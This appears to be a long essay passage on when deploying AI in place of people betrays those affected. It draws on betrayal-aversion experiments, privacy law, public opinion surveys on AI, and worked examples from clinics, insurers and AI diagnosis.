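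In some cases it also makes no sense to imagine AI doing the job better. A machine that covers 100 metres in five seconds has not outperformed a sprinter, because spectators came to see what a human body can do. Many believers think that only an ordained person can give absolution, so for them a chatbot that recites the words perfectly has not absolved anyone. People who reject an AI athlete or priest in the advanced scenario may have considered the benefits and concluded that the main one is missing. The same applies to the condolence message, because better prose doesn't replace the friend's attention.

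This defence covers fewer cases than one might infer from the 12% of occupations. It does not obviously cover the administrative law judge, whose work includes deciding benefit claims. A claimant wants a correct and fair decision, and an AI system might give her one. Defending a human judge however good AI becomes requires an argument like Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's, that those who judge citizens should be open to judgment themselves. That argument may be wrong, but unlike a repugnance score of 5.62, it gives a deployer and a claimant a reason they can both examine.

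Some objections that look like principles rest on factual beliefs. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines partly because machines can't feel. Anyone who objects only for that reason should reconsider if machines turn out to feel, or if feeling turns out not to improve the decision. A parent who objects to an AI childminder because small children need a lasting bond with a person is also relying on a factual claim. Her objection is a good one because the evidence supports that claim well, not because she would never change her mind.

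Comparing AI with a human stand-in also helps here. If customers object only to AI, the deployer can ask what they would lose without a qualified human. A patient who wants a human to read her scan because "it's just wrong otherwise" hasn't given a reason, but there may be one that the clinic has overlooked, such as a promise in its own invitation letter. People are often bad at explaining sound intuitions, so it shouldn't count heavily against them if they can't give a reason on the spot.

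A principled objection to AI may be sound for the person who holds it without applying to everyone. Suppose the public thinks that marriage therapy must remain human, and a couple facing a nine-month wait for a therapist decide to use an AI one in the meantime. They know what they are getting and nobody has broken a commitment to them, so other people's repugnance gives the clinic little reason to refuse. A second couple have a human therapist who asks them to email her between sessions, and she has AI answer in her name. They may be happy with AI in general, but they confided in her because she offered to read what they wrote. They therefore have a complaint that the first couple lack, although both couples would appear under the same occupation in the survey.

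## Predicting another person's reaction and weighing it

Before she had AI answer her clients' emails, the therapist could have tried to imagine how the clients would react. Under the prediction version of the anticipated-betrayal test, she must forecast their actual reaction, and under the reflective version, the reaction they would have with better information. Even if her forecast is accurate, she must still decide how much their feelings should count, particularly if they disagree with one another or if the AI gives better advice than she does.

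### Imagining a reaction and asking about it

People misjudge even their own future feelings. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and how long the effect will last. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues found that assistant professors overestimated how long being denied tenure would make them unhappy. Wilson and Gilbert think that people who imagine a bad event focus on it, forget everything else that will be going on in their lives, and underrate their own ability to come to terms with it. Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that some of the apparent error comes from the questions, because researchers often asked people to predict how they would feel about an event and later asked how they felt in general.

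A feeling of betrayal counts under the test even if it is brief, so this bias matters less for predicting whether a patient will feel betrayed than for deciding how much weight to give the feeling. It also affects surveys, because a respondent who says she would feel betrayed is also predicting a reaction.

A deployer has to predict how someone else will feel, and the usual advice is to put yourself in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this advice in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking*. Participants had to read emotions from faces, spot fake smiles and lies, or predict what their spouse would like. Those who followed the advice were no more accurate than the others and, if anything, slightly less so, though they sometimes felt more confident. When the researchers described several tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 people, about 68% expected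 the advice to improve accuracy.

The advice did make people rely less on their own opinions, but that helps only if they replace those opinions with something better. Eyal and colleagues cite an older experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming that their spouse agreed with them. In the last of the 25 experiments, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining their perspective did not. A conversation provides information that someone who only imagines the other person's perspective doesn't have.

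The research review *Through a looking glass darkly* also concludes that asking the person is the most widely effective method, and adds that people are largely unable to tell when their method works. A clinic manager who can vividly picture a patient's reaction therefore shouldn't treat the vividness as evidence that she is right. These studies were not about betrayal, but her task is probably harder than predicting a spouse's taste in films, because she hardly knows the patient.

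She may also want a particular answer. If she has already budgeted for the savings from automated phone calls, she can easily picture an easygoing patient instead of an anxious one, or think of the plan as "faster reminders" rather than "nobody from the clinic will ring you". She can do this without being dishonest, and trying harder to imagine the patient may only make her surer of the answer she wanted. It would help if she wrote down her forecast first and then had someone with no stake in the savings ask the patients.

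The answers will depend on what patients think the question means. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), participants considered how a writer had used AI and whether its role was like that of an ordinary tool or a human helper. One participant thought disclosure was unnecessary because the AI had done no more than "a friend to bounce ideas off". A patient who hears only that the clinic "uses AI" cannot make these distinctions.

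Patients can also mispredict their own reactions. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports this kind of error among people considering AI help with their email. A clinic would therefore learn more by announcing a one-week trial of the calls and asking patients about them afterwards than by surveying patients before anyone has received a call.

### What peer supporters expected

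In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected guesses about how people in distress would take AI-assisted replies. They built a writing tool inside a copy of Reddit, and 15 members of online mental health communities used it to answer real posts. The tool could draft a whole reply or suggest changes to the participant's own. Participants rated the resulting replies about 4.6 out of 5 for empathy on average in both cases.

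Participants were much less sure that recipients would be pleased. One said that if she learned a reply to her was AI-generated, she would be very upset and consider it "a violation of trust". A community moderator thought that someone with suicidal thoughts might feel worse after discovering this than if nobody had answered. Another participant would use the tool to reply to an anonymous stranger but not to someone she knew. Several participants said they would refuse to use the tool for such posts however good it was.

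Kim and colleagues didn't ask any recipients. They name five participants who discussed how recipients would react, and only one of the five described herself mainly as someone who seeks support. Three mostly read other people's posts, and the fifth was the moderator. The moderator's prediction also depends on what he compares an AI-assisted reply with, and his comparison may be right for some people and wrong for others. Eight of the 15 participants were mainly observers who found supportive replies hard to write, and several of them said the tool would make them more willing to respond, so for some people in distress the alternative to an AI-assisted reply is no reply.

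Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar measured recipients' reactions in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025). In four situations, people harshly judged senders who disclosed using AI, so the peer supporters were probably right that recipients would react negatively.

Kim's participants may have overestimated how far suspicion would spread. They feared "authorship spillover", meaning that once people knew a tool for generating replies was available, they would start to doubt replies that humans had written unaided. But when Zhu and Molnar told participants that a message might be AI-generated, their opinion of the sender was much closer to their opinion of human writers than to their opinion of AI users. Almost half of these participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Suspicion could still be greater in a community where every comment box has a button for generating a reply.

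The reaction also depends on the message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) compared apologies with messages that blamed the recipient, each with or without an AI label. The label made a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, so an apology did less to show that the sender was warm and an accusation did less to show that he was cold. Someone who assumes that AI always makes a sender look worse will therefore sometimes mispredict the reaction.

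Researchers could test this more directly by having supporters guess how a particular person would react to a particular reply, and then asking that person. They could test a language model's guesses in the same way. They would need to score its predictions for individuals as well as for averages, because a model can correctly predict that 12% of a clinic's patients will object without identifying which ones.

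### A forecast of 1,000 reactions

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a clinic wants AI to make follow-up calls to 1,000 patients, of whom 120 would feel betrayed. It forecasts each patient's reaction from her age, her history with the clinic and her past complaints. The forecast correctly flags 60% of the patients who would feel betrayed and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- 60% of 120 = 72 patients correctly flagged
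- 10% of 880 = 88 patients wrongly flagged
- 72 + 88 = 160 patients flagged in all

Only 45% of the flagged patients would feel betrayed, and the forecast misses 48 others who would. It is right about 864 of the 1,000 patients, or 86.4%, whereas assuming that nobody would feel betrayed would be right about 88%. When few people would feel betrayed, a deployer's predictions can be very accurate overall and still miss every person who would.

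The clinic could instead tell each patient by message that AI will make the calls unless she asks for a person. Suppose 30% of patients don't answer, they are as likely as the others to feel betrayed, and the only patients who ask for a person are those who would otherwise feel betrayed. The clinic then has to decide what to do about the 300 who didn't answer.

| What the clinic does | Patients who get a human call | Patients who feel betrayed |
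|---|---|---|
| Automates every call | 0 | 120 |
| Follows the forecast | 160 | 48 |
| Asks, and automates calls to those who don't answer | 84 | 36 |
| Asks, and uses the forecast for those who don't answer | about 132 | about 14 |
| Asks, and has a person call those who don't answer | 384 | 0 |

Even if the clinic treats silence as agreement, asking patients leaves fewer of them feeling betrayed than forecasting does, and it requires about half as many human calls. The forecast is still useful for patients who don't reply. In practice, some patients would ask for a person merely because they prefer one, which would raise the number of human calls. The patients who don't reply may be those who find messages hardest to read, and they could be more likely than average to mind getting AI. The clinic also has to honour the answers, since a patient who asks for a person and gets AI has stronger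 grounds for complaint than one whom nobody asked.

Deployers can't always ask the affected person. A patient may be unconscious, and someone can hardly ask a bereaved friend to approve plans for a condolence message. Deployers then have to rely on a prediction of the person's reaction and on what they know they owe that person.

In this example, if the clinic follows the forecast, it makes about 2.2 human calls for each feeling of betrayal it prevents. If it also had people call the 840 patients the forecast didn't flag, it would make 17.5 additional calls for each further betrayal it prevented. To decide whether those additional calls are worthwhile, the clinic needs to know how bad a betrayal is and what the callers could otherwise do for patients.

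### When affected people disagree

If the clinic can't offer a choice, one arrangement has to serve both the 120 patients who would feel betrayed and the 880 who wouldn't. Majority rule favours automation, but it gives a patient who would save two minutes as much influence as one who would feel abandoned. It would also let the majority release the clinic from a promise it made to someone else.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) supports a different approach. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. We test a principle by comparing individuals' complaints one against one, without adding up the small complaints of many people. In Scanlon's example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks after an accident in a television station's transmitter room. The station can rescue him at once only by interrupting a football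 match watched by a huge audience. Scanlon thought it should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no viewer's complaint comes close to his.

Suppose a nurse promised one of the clinic's patients, after a miscarriage, to call her personally. If having humans make the calls means everyone else waits slightly longer, this patient has the strongest complaint against automating them, even if she is the only one who minds. But suppose human callers could reach only 600 of the 1,000 patients, and one of the other 400 has an infection that a call would have caught. He then has a stronger complaint against keeping the calls human than she has against automating them.

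For Scanlon, a complaint's strength depends on reasons that other people could recognise, not on how upset someone is. A patient who would be furious about any use of AI may therefore have a weaker complaint than one who would be mildly hurt by a broken promise. This view fits the warrant version of the test much better than the prediction version. The main difficulty is that the number of people affected sometimes seems to matter. If automated calls would spare hundreds of patients a week of pain, it is hard to believe that one person's slightly stronger complaint should always outweigh theirs.

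An individual opt-out avoids much of this problem, because the 120 can have human callers while the 880 have AI. It isn't possible when everyone receives the same thing, such as a eulogy or an email to a whole campus. It can also fail to offer a real choice, for example if patients who ask for a person wait six weeks longer. The clinic then has to decide how much delay it may impose on people who want a human, which means comparing complaints again.

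### Betrayal aversion

Economists have measured how much people will give up to avoid a betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered participants a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one game, another participant decided the gambler's payment, and earned $15 by giving the gambler $15 or $22 by giving the gambler $8. In another game, chance decided, with the same payments to both people. The gamblers stated the lowest probability of receiving $15 at which they would give up the certain $10.

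On average, they required a probability of 0.32 when chance decided and 0.54 when a person did. Someone who cared only about the average payment would have accepted about 0.29 in both games. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to a cost of betrayal on top of the lost money. If *U* is how much a person values a result, the lowest probability she will accept, *p*, makes the certain payment and the gamble equally attractive:

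U(certain) = p × U(good) + (1 − p) × U(bad)

p = [U(certain) − U(bad)] ÷ [U(good) − U(bad)]

Betrayal makes the bad result feel worse, so *p* has to rise. We can roughly estimate the cost by assuming that people value money in proportion to its amount and that betrayal explains the whole gap. When *p* is 0.32, receiving $8 through bad luck feels like receiving about $7.65. When *p* is 0.54, receiving $8 through betrayal feels like receiving about $4.13. The betrayal therefore costs about $3.50, more than the $2 the gambler actually loses.

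Only 60 people, all students, gambled in the two games. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) later reported a similar general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. But people might demand better odds from a person for other reasons, such as a dislike of giving up control. *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) argues that ambiguity can explain its own findings without betrayal aversion, since people may be more uncomfortable with unknown odds when those odds depend on other people.

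Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, kept the odds the same and varied only whether people could find out that their partner had betrayed them. Investment was about a third lower when they could find out. In the game, which the same researchers describe in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (2011), an investor could split $10 evenly with a partner or trust the partner with it. If the investor trusted the partner, the money tripled to $30, and the partner then either split it evenly or kept $28 and left the investor $2.

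When an investor's payment depended on her own partner's decision, 65.4% of investors trusted. When the researchers instead paid her according to a decision drawn at random from all the partners' decisions, so that she never learned what her own partner had done, 92% trusted. When investors could choose between the two arrangements, all of them took the risk in one form or the other. Ambiguity doesn't explain the gap between 65.4% and 92% very well, because the odds were equally unknown in both versions.

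Betrayal aversion could sometimes favour automation, so none of this shows that people are more afraid of betrayal when AI replaces a human. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants preferred to leave an outcome to chance rather than to a person who could profit at their expense. In the same way, a patient might prefer advice from a program to advice from a surgeon who earns a fee for every operation. Betrayal aversion would not favour automation if the hospital had adjusted the program to recommend more operations, because the patient could then fear betrayal by the hospital instead.

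People can also feel betrayed by a product, as Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff found in 2003 in experiments that Sunstein (2005) describes in *Moral heuristics*. Participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag would kill them. More than two thirds of participants chose the first car. In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers of the first car would die, compared with 101 drivers of the second, including one killed by the air bag. These participants accepted 99 more deaths to avoid one caused by the air bag. When no betrayal was involved, people preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk, so the participants hadn't misread the numbers.

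### Is betrayal aversion a bias or a value?

Sunstein considers the choice of car a mistake. He thinks people follow a rule of thumb, "punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust", which works well for babysitters and security guards but not for air bags. In his view, we should choose an air bag if and only if it lowers the total risk. In a reply to critics, *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), he argues that we can recognise errors like this without endorsing any contentious moral view.

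Later experiments give him some support. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that people chose the safer product more often when something dampened their emotions, such as a visual display of the risks. If people's preference for the more dangerous car weakens once they can see the risks clearly, they probably would not want to keep it. But positive imagery also weakened the preference, even though it gave people no information about air bags. A clinic applying the reflective version of the test should therefore count a change of mind only if it comes from better information, such as a clear chart of the risks, and not from a photograph of a smiling nurse.

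In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff found that people were less averse to betrayal when choosing for someone else than when choosing for themselves. In 2005, Sunstein had seen every reason to expect that people would be just as averse when choosing for friends or relatives. Perhaps distance helps people think clearly, or perhaps they overlook something that matters to the person who has to live with the choice. Either way, a deployer always decides for someone else, so even a sincere one is likely to feel less strongly about a possible betrayal than the affected person does.

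In a commentary that accompanied Sunstein's article, Koehler and Gershoff defended the aversion as reasonable. When an air bag kills a driver who would have survived the crash, it can also destroy his family's trust in car makers and safety agencies and leave them feeling that nothing protects them. If betrayals have such wider effects, it isn't irrational to accept some extra risk to avoid them, though they agreed that avoiding betrayal at any cost would be unreasonable.

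Betrayal aversion may also make other people behave better. In Aimone and Houser's 2011 experiment, 66.3% of partners kept the $28 when they had no reason to think that investors would be prevented from learning what their own partner had done. When both sides knew that investors would never find out, 85.3% kept it. A typical investor then expected to make $3.91 by trusting, less than the guaranteed $5 she gave up, and only 58.8% of investors trusted. Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, similarly found that more people betrayed a partner's trust when the experiment obscured what they had done.

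The investors who preferred not to know were therefore better off only as long as their partners didn't know about this preference. A company or clinic deploying AI could argue that patients are happier not knowing who answers their messages. Some may be, but a clinic that is certain they will never find out has less reason to answer carefully.

The defence is strongest where someone can respond to the threat of resentment. An insurer has a reason to keep its promises if it knows that customers hate broken ones, and so does a car maker that fears a scandal over its air bags. That is a reason to use complaints, lost business or the law to punish deployers who betray people, but it is a much weaker reason for one driver to choose the car that is twice as likely to kill her. Even if the family's loss of trust matters a great deal, it is hard to see how one death caused by an air bag could be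 worse than a hundred deaths caused by the crash itself.

### AI diagnosis

The conflict between betrayal and accuracy is sharpest when AI does a task much better than people. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

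Suppose a hospital has 100 patients like those in the very hard cases, and all of them would feel betrayed if AI made the diagnosis. If the hospital keeps its physicians, it spares all 100 that feeling, but 47 more of them get a wrong diagnosis than would with the AI. That is nearly one additional wrong diagnosis for every two people spared. Some wrong diagnoses make little difference to treatment, but in serious illness many would. Unless feeling betrayed is almost as bad as having an undiagnosed disease, the hospital should use the AI.

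As with the air bag, some patients would be worse off. The AI is wrong in 17 cases, and a physician might have been right in some of them. Even if physicians would have got all 17 right, there would be 64 patients whom the AI diagnosed correctly and a physician would not have. The 17 would have good reason to be upset. But before the diagnosis, none of them could have known which group they would be in, and each had a much better chance of a correct diagnosis with the AI.

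The hospital can often avoid most of the feeling of betrayal without giving up the AI's accuracy. Patients may want a doctor to examine them, explain the diagnosis and stay responsible for their care, and she can do all of this while relying on the AI to identify the disease. The risk is that she will overrule it when it is right. If she replaced its answer with her own in a quarter of the hard cases, chosen at random, the share of correct diagnoses would fall from 83% to about 71%. Doctors who know when to doubt the AI would do better than that, but the 83% and 36% figures are for AI and physicians working separately, so they don't show how much better.

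A patient who still wants a human to make her diagnosis can accept the additional risk for herself, just as she can refuse an operation. The hospital should make sure she understands the figures, preferably with a clear chart, and shouldn't make her feel foolish for refusing. Her refusal gives it no reason to withhold the AI from other patients. A parent who refuses it on behalf of a sick child has a weaker claim, because the parent would feel betrayed but the child would bear the risk. When the gap in accuracy is this large and the illness is serious, the hospital has the same kind of reason to challenge the refusal as when parents turn down a treatment their child urgently needs.

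## How expectations change as AI becomes normal

Most patients who would feel betrayed by an AI diagnosis grew up with doctors diagnosing them. If hospitals use AI anyway, the next generation may not feel betrayed, and the anticipated-betrayal test will then permit what it used to forbid. The *circularity problem* is that if only violated expectations count, a deployer can make any automation acceptable by using it until people expect it.

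A deployer that automates slowly may avoid upsetting anyone, even during the transition. Suppose an insurer's customers feel betrayed only when the share of claims decided by AI rises by more than 15 percentage points in a year. They would all feel betrayed if the insurer automated every claim at once, but it could automate another 10% of all claims each year and finish in ten years without anyone feeling betrayed.

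How serious the circularity is depends on which expectations change. Predictive expectations, about what will happen, change almost automatically as practice changes. The problem is most serious if normative expectations, about what should happen, also change to match practice.

### Reasonable expectations of privacy

American lawyers have worried about the same circularity for decades. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged phone booth, Justice Harlan proposed a test that courts still use. The police carry out a search, for which they usually need a warrant, when they invade an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable. But what people can reasonably expect depends partly on what courts let the police do. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that officers would now enter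 homes without warrants, after which nobody could expect privacy at home. The Court said judges would then have to ask what people are entitled to expect rather than what they do expect.

Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), tested whether people's expectations follow the law. In June 2014, the Supreme Court unexpectedly ruled in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed about 4,100 Americans in four separate samples, one before the ruling and three after it. They asked whether an arrested person would expect the police to carry out various phone searches, and whether the police would need a warrant.

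| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of privacy (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |

Expectations rose slightly after the ruling, but only among the 40% of people who had heard of it, and the effect was gone within a year. Views about searches of cars and bodies did not change significantly at any point.

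*Riley* gave people more privacy, however, and the circularity problem concerns losing it. The surveys may also show a slower change. On the same kind of scale, the expectation that police would not secretly switch on someone's webcam fell from 4.03 before the ruling to 3.75 two years later, and the figure for facial recognition at sports events fell from 2.67 to 2.47. The ruling can't easily explain these declines, because it increased privacy and neither figure had moved much a week after it.

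A comparison over thirty years found little sign that expectations of privacy had eroded. Jacobi and Jaeger (2024), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, had 118 people rate the intrusiveness of various police methods from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with those from a 1993 study. The rating for following a pedestrian in a police car rose from 33 to 59, and the rating for reading someone's bank records rose from 72 to 86, although courts had allowed police to read bank records all along. The only significant fall was for questioning someone on the pavement for ten minutes, from 70 to 46. The sample was small and recruited online, so the exact figures mean little, but they don't support the idea that people generally come to accept whatever the authorities do.

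Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that people do get used to surveillance, through many intrusions that are each too small to fight over. They point to cameras in doorbells and glasses, and to facial recognition, which was once science fiction and now unlocks phones. Each intrusion makes the next seem modest, and people become resigned. A law based on their expectations then permits whatever they will tolerate.

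Both sides may be right, because people can only get used to what they notice. Kugler and Strahilevitz point out that most police searches are invisible to most of the public. But people do see doorbell cameras, and street questioning, the exception in Jacobi and Jaeger's results, is among the most visible and widely reported police activities. If so, an insurer that hides its use of AI won't change what customers expect, and they may feel as betrayed in the tenth year as in the first. A phone company that has a chatbot answer every call will change its customers' expectations much sooner. Circularity is therefore mainly a problem with open automation, and disclosure can't fix it, because disclosure is how people get used to the practice.

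### Why permission tends to last

Austin objects to contextual integrity on the grounds that a society used to surveillance loses its benchmark, and Prégent takes up this objection. It applies to insurance too. Once AI decides claims at every insurer, a new system that does so doesn't depart from any entrenched norm, so an analyst may stop before judging it on its merits.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis adds that companies' court victories over consumers tend to be permanent, while their losses are temporary. If a court wrongly forbids a company to use customers' data in some way, the company can change a detail and try again. If the court wrongly allows the practice, customers can't force a new hearing by changing a detail, because they don't control the practice. Meanwhile, people get used to it, until it becomes the norm against which courts judge the next case.

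Even fairly reliable courts wouldn't prevent this. If a court wrongly allows a bad practice one time in ten, and a company brings it back in ten slightly different forms, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This assumes that each court decides independently, and courts that follow earlier rulings would do better. Deployers who apply the anticipated-betrayal test to themselves are even less constrained, because they can repeat the forecast every year and need only one favourable result to start the practice.

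Diamantis suggests that some practices, such as facial recognition in public places, might be ruled out even if people get used to them. Hartzog and colleagues also favour bans, along with rules about how companies design their products. A ban stops expectations from drifting, but it can also remain after the reasons for it are gone, and nobody finds out whether the public would have been right to change its mind.

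### Adaptive preferences and common behaviour

People who stop objecting may have adapted to having no choice. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*, which change to fit what is available without the person intending it, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want less, and from learning through experience that you prefer something else.

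The economist Amartya Sen worried that adaptation makes satisfaction a poor measure of how people are doing. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, whose health was probably no better. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and didn't think their conditions were unhealthy until they learned otherwise from a government programme. She concluded that we need an account of what people are owed that doesn't depend on what they have learned to want.

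A claimant who no longer hopes to speak to a person at her insurer may be adapting in the same way. Her loss is far smaller than the widows', but the insurer can misread it in the same way. If complaints fall each year after it removes its human reviewers, it may conclude that customers now prefer AI, when they have only stopped asking for what they can't get.

People can also change their minds about a practice merely because it has become common, even if they had no personal loss to adapt to. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which participants watched people behave generously or selfishly towards a group. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most people behaved that way than when few did. In a simulated population whose members all judged this way, norms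 stayed stable for long periods and then changed suddenly, because once enough members behaved differently, the new behaviour gained approval by being common.

Later research supports the basic finding. In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told people how common a behaviour was, which changed their beliefs about whether others approve of it and whether it is right (*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*). *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports a similar pattern in a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries. Those who thought behaviour such as cheating on taxes was more frequent also tended to think it was more justified. The survey can't show which belief came first, since people who cheat on their taxes have a reason to believe that everyone does it.

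Jacobi and Jaeger's work suggests how a deployer could exploit this tendency. In an experiment, they told participants what share of the public believed that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in some kind of data. Participants who were told that a majority held this belief expected more privacy themselves than those who were told that only 23% did, and it made no difference whether the majority was 51% or 89%. In a follow-up article, Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) found much less evidence that court rulings or police practice affect people's beliefs. An insurer might therefore change expectations faster by announcing that most customers are happy with AI decisions than by using AI to make them. If the announcement relies on a survey of customers who have never had a claim refused, it could be accurate and still mislead customers who have.

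People may judge a selfish act a little less harshly when it is common and still think it is wrong. Researchers would have to measure these judgments repeatedly to learn how far this tendency applies to AI.

### What surveys show about AI

Wide use of AI has not yet brought general approval, at least in the United States. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports their answers.

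| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around when ChatGPT became popular. The figures have hardly changed since then, even as AI has spread into offices, schools and clinics. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares Pew's result with four other surveys of randomly recruited Americans. The wording affected the size of the gap, but in all five surveys more people were negative than positive.

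Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey conducted with Bentley University, shows a less steady trend. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The 2025 figure alone could have suggested that people were getting used to AI. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% to 47% between 2023 and 2026, even though they had become more familiar with AI.

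Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports a 2026 Gallup study in which positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine. People who used AI more often also tended to trust it more, and countries with more users tended to be more positive. But comparing countries at one moment doesn't show how attitudes change over time. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quotes the Gallup scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell, who doesn't know whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or comfortable people use it more. If greater use reliably produced approval, Americans should have warmed to AI since 2021, but they haven't.

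The polling company Ipsos has tracked opinion on AI in many countries for five years. Excitement and nervousness are now almost equal across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), and attitudes have changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, much as in Pew's American figures. Countries differ widely, however. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50%. The averages also need to be compared with care from year to year because Ipsos has not always surveyed the same countries, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes.

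These questions are about AI in general, so the answers include fears about jobs and human extinction. The answers can't show what people expect from an insurer or a clinic. Someone may worry more about AI each year while becoming less surprised when a chatbot answers the phone.

Gallup also asked Americans how AI compares with people at particular tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI was worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of this shift was toward thinking AI was about as good as a person, not better. Opinion hardly changed for hiring recommendations. The general mood got worse, even though Friis and Riley found that many more people support automation when they imagine AI outperforming humans. This suggests that doubts about ability are not driving the worsening mood.

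Experiments have been repeated less often than surveys. When Zhao repeated one of Rubin and colleagues' studies with a newer AI model, the preference for messages labelled as human was no weaker. The robot-court researchers first measured a fairness gap between human and AI decisions in 2020 and found one again in experiments published in 2026. Neither comparison followed the same people or covered a long period, but they give deployers no reason to assume that such reactions will soon disappear.

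Researchers could measure circularity directly by asking patients at the same clinics every year whether they think a person will read their scans and whether they think the clinic owes them a human reader. If the share who thought a person would read their scans fell while the share who thought they were owed a human reader stayed the same, practice would be changing patients' predictions but not their beliefs about what they are owed.

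### Life insurance, IVF and adultery

Some moral objections to new practices have faded almost completely. In *Morals and Markets* (1979), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer described how many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought life insurance sacrilegious because it put a price on a human life. Wives were among the strongest opponents, even though they stood to receive the money, and some thought that accepting it meant profiting from a husband's death. Sales began to grow quickly in the 1840s, and by the end of the century a responsible father was expected to buy a policy.

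Zelizer thought that more than familiarity had led people to accept life insurance. Families in growing cities could rely less on neighbours and relatives for help, so widows needed money more. Insurers, helped by sympathetic clergymen, also changed what buying a policy meant by presenting it as a last act of care for one's family. Life insurance had a real benefit, but the companies that promoted the new attitude also gained from it.

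In vitro fertilisation (IVF) became acceptable faster. Before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978, critics such as the theologian Paul Ramsey warned that the procedure might harm the children it produced. Millions of healthy births have largely answered that objection. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable. The Catholic Church still opposes it for reasons other than the children's health, including the belief that conception should not be separated from sex between husband and wife.

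Being common isn't always enough to make behaviour acceptable. Adultery has been common for as long as there have been marriages, and people still condemn it. About nine in ten Americans have called it morally wrong in Gallup's polls since 2001. In the General Social Survey, another long-running American survey, the share who thought it always wrong rose between the early 1970s and the late 1990s, even as sex before marriage became much more acceptable.

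Adultery usually breaks a promise to a particular person, while sex between two unmarried people need not. Someone who learns that many husbands are unfaithful may become less confident about her own, but she doesn't conclude that he no longer owes her fidelity. Similarly, an insurer that promises a human review still owes one, even if every other insurer breaks the same promise. Three cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a general law, and promises themselves can change, as when couples agree to an open marriage. Still, the cases are some evidence that when a behavior becomes common, objections to the behavior itself fade more easily than objections to breaking a promise.

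### Moral learning or resignation

An objection to AI may fade because people have learned that it was mistaken or because they have given up on getting what they wanted, and complaints will fall in either case.

One difference is whether the original objection has been resolved. Parents who feared that IVF would harm children could see how children born through it developed. Patients who feared that AI would miss cancers have learned something if they change their minds after years of results show that it finds more of them. A claimant who objected that AI ignored her circumstances has learned nothing if the system still ignores them and she has just stopped writing them down.

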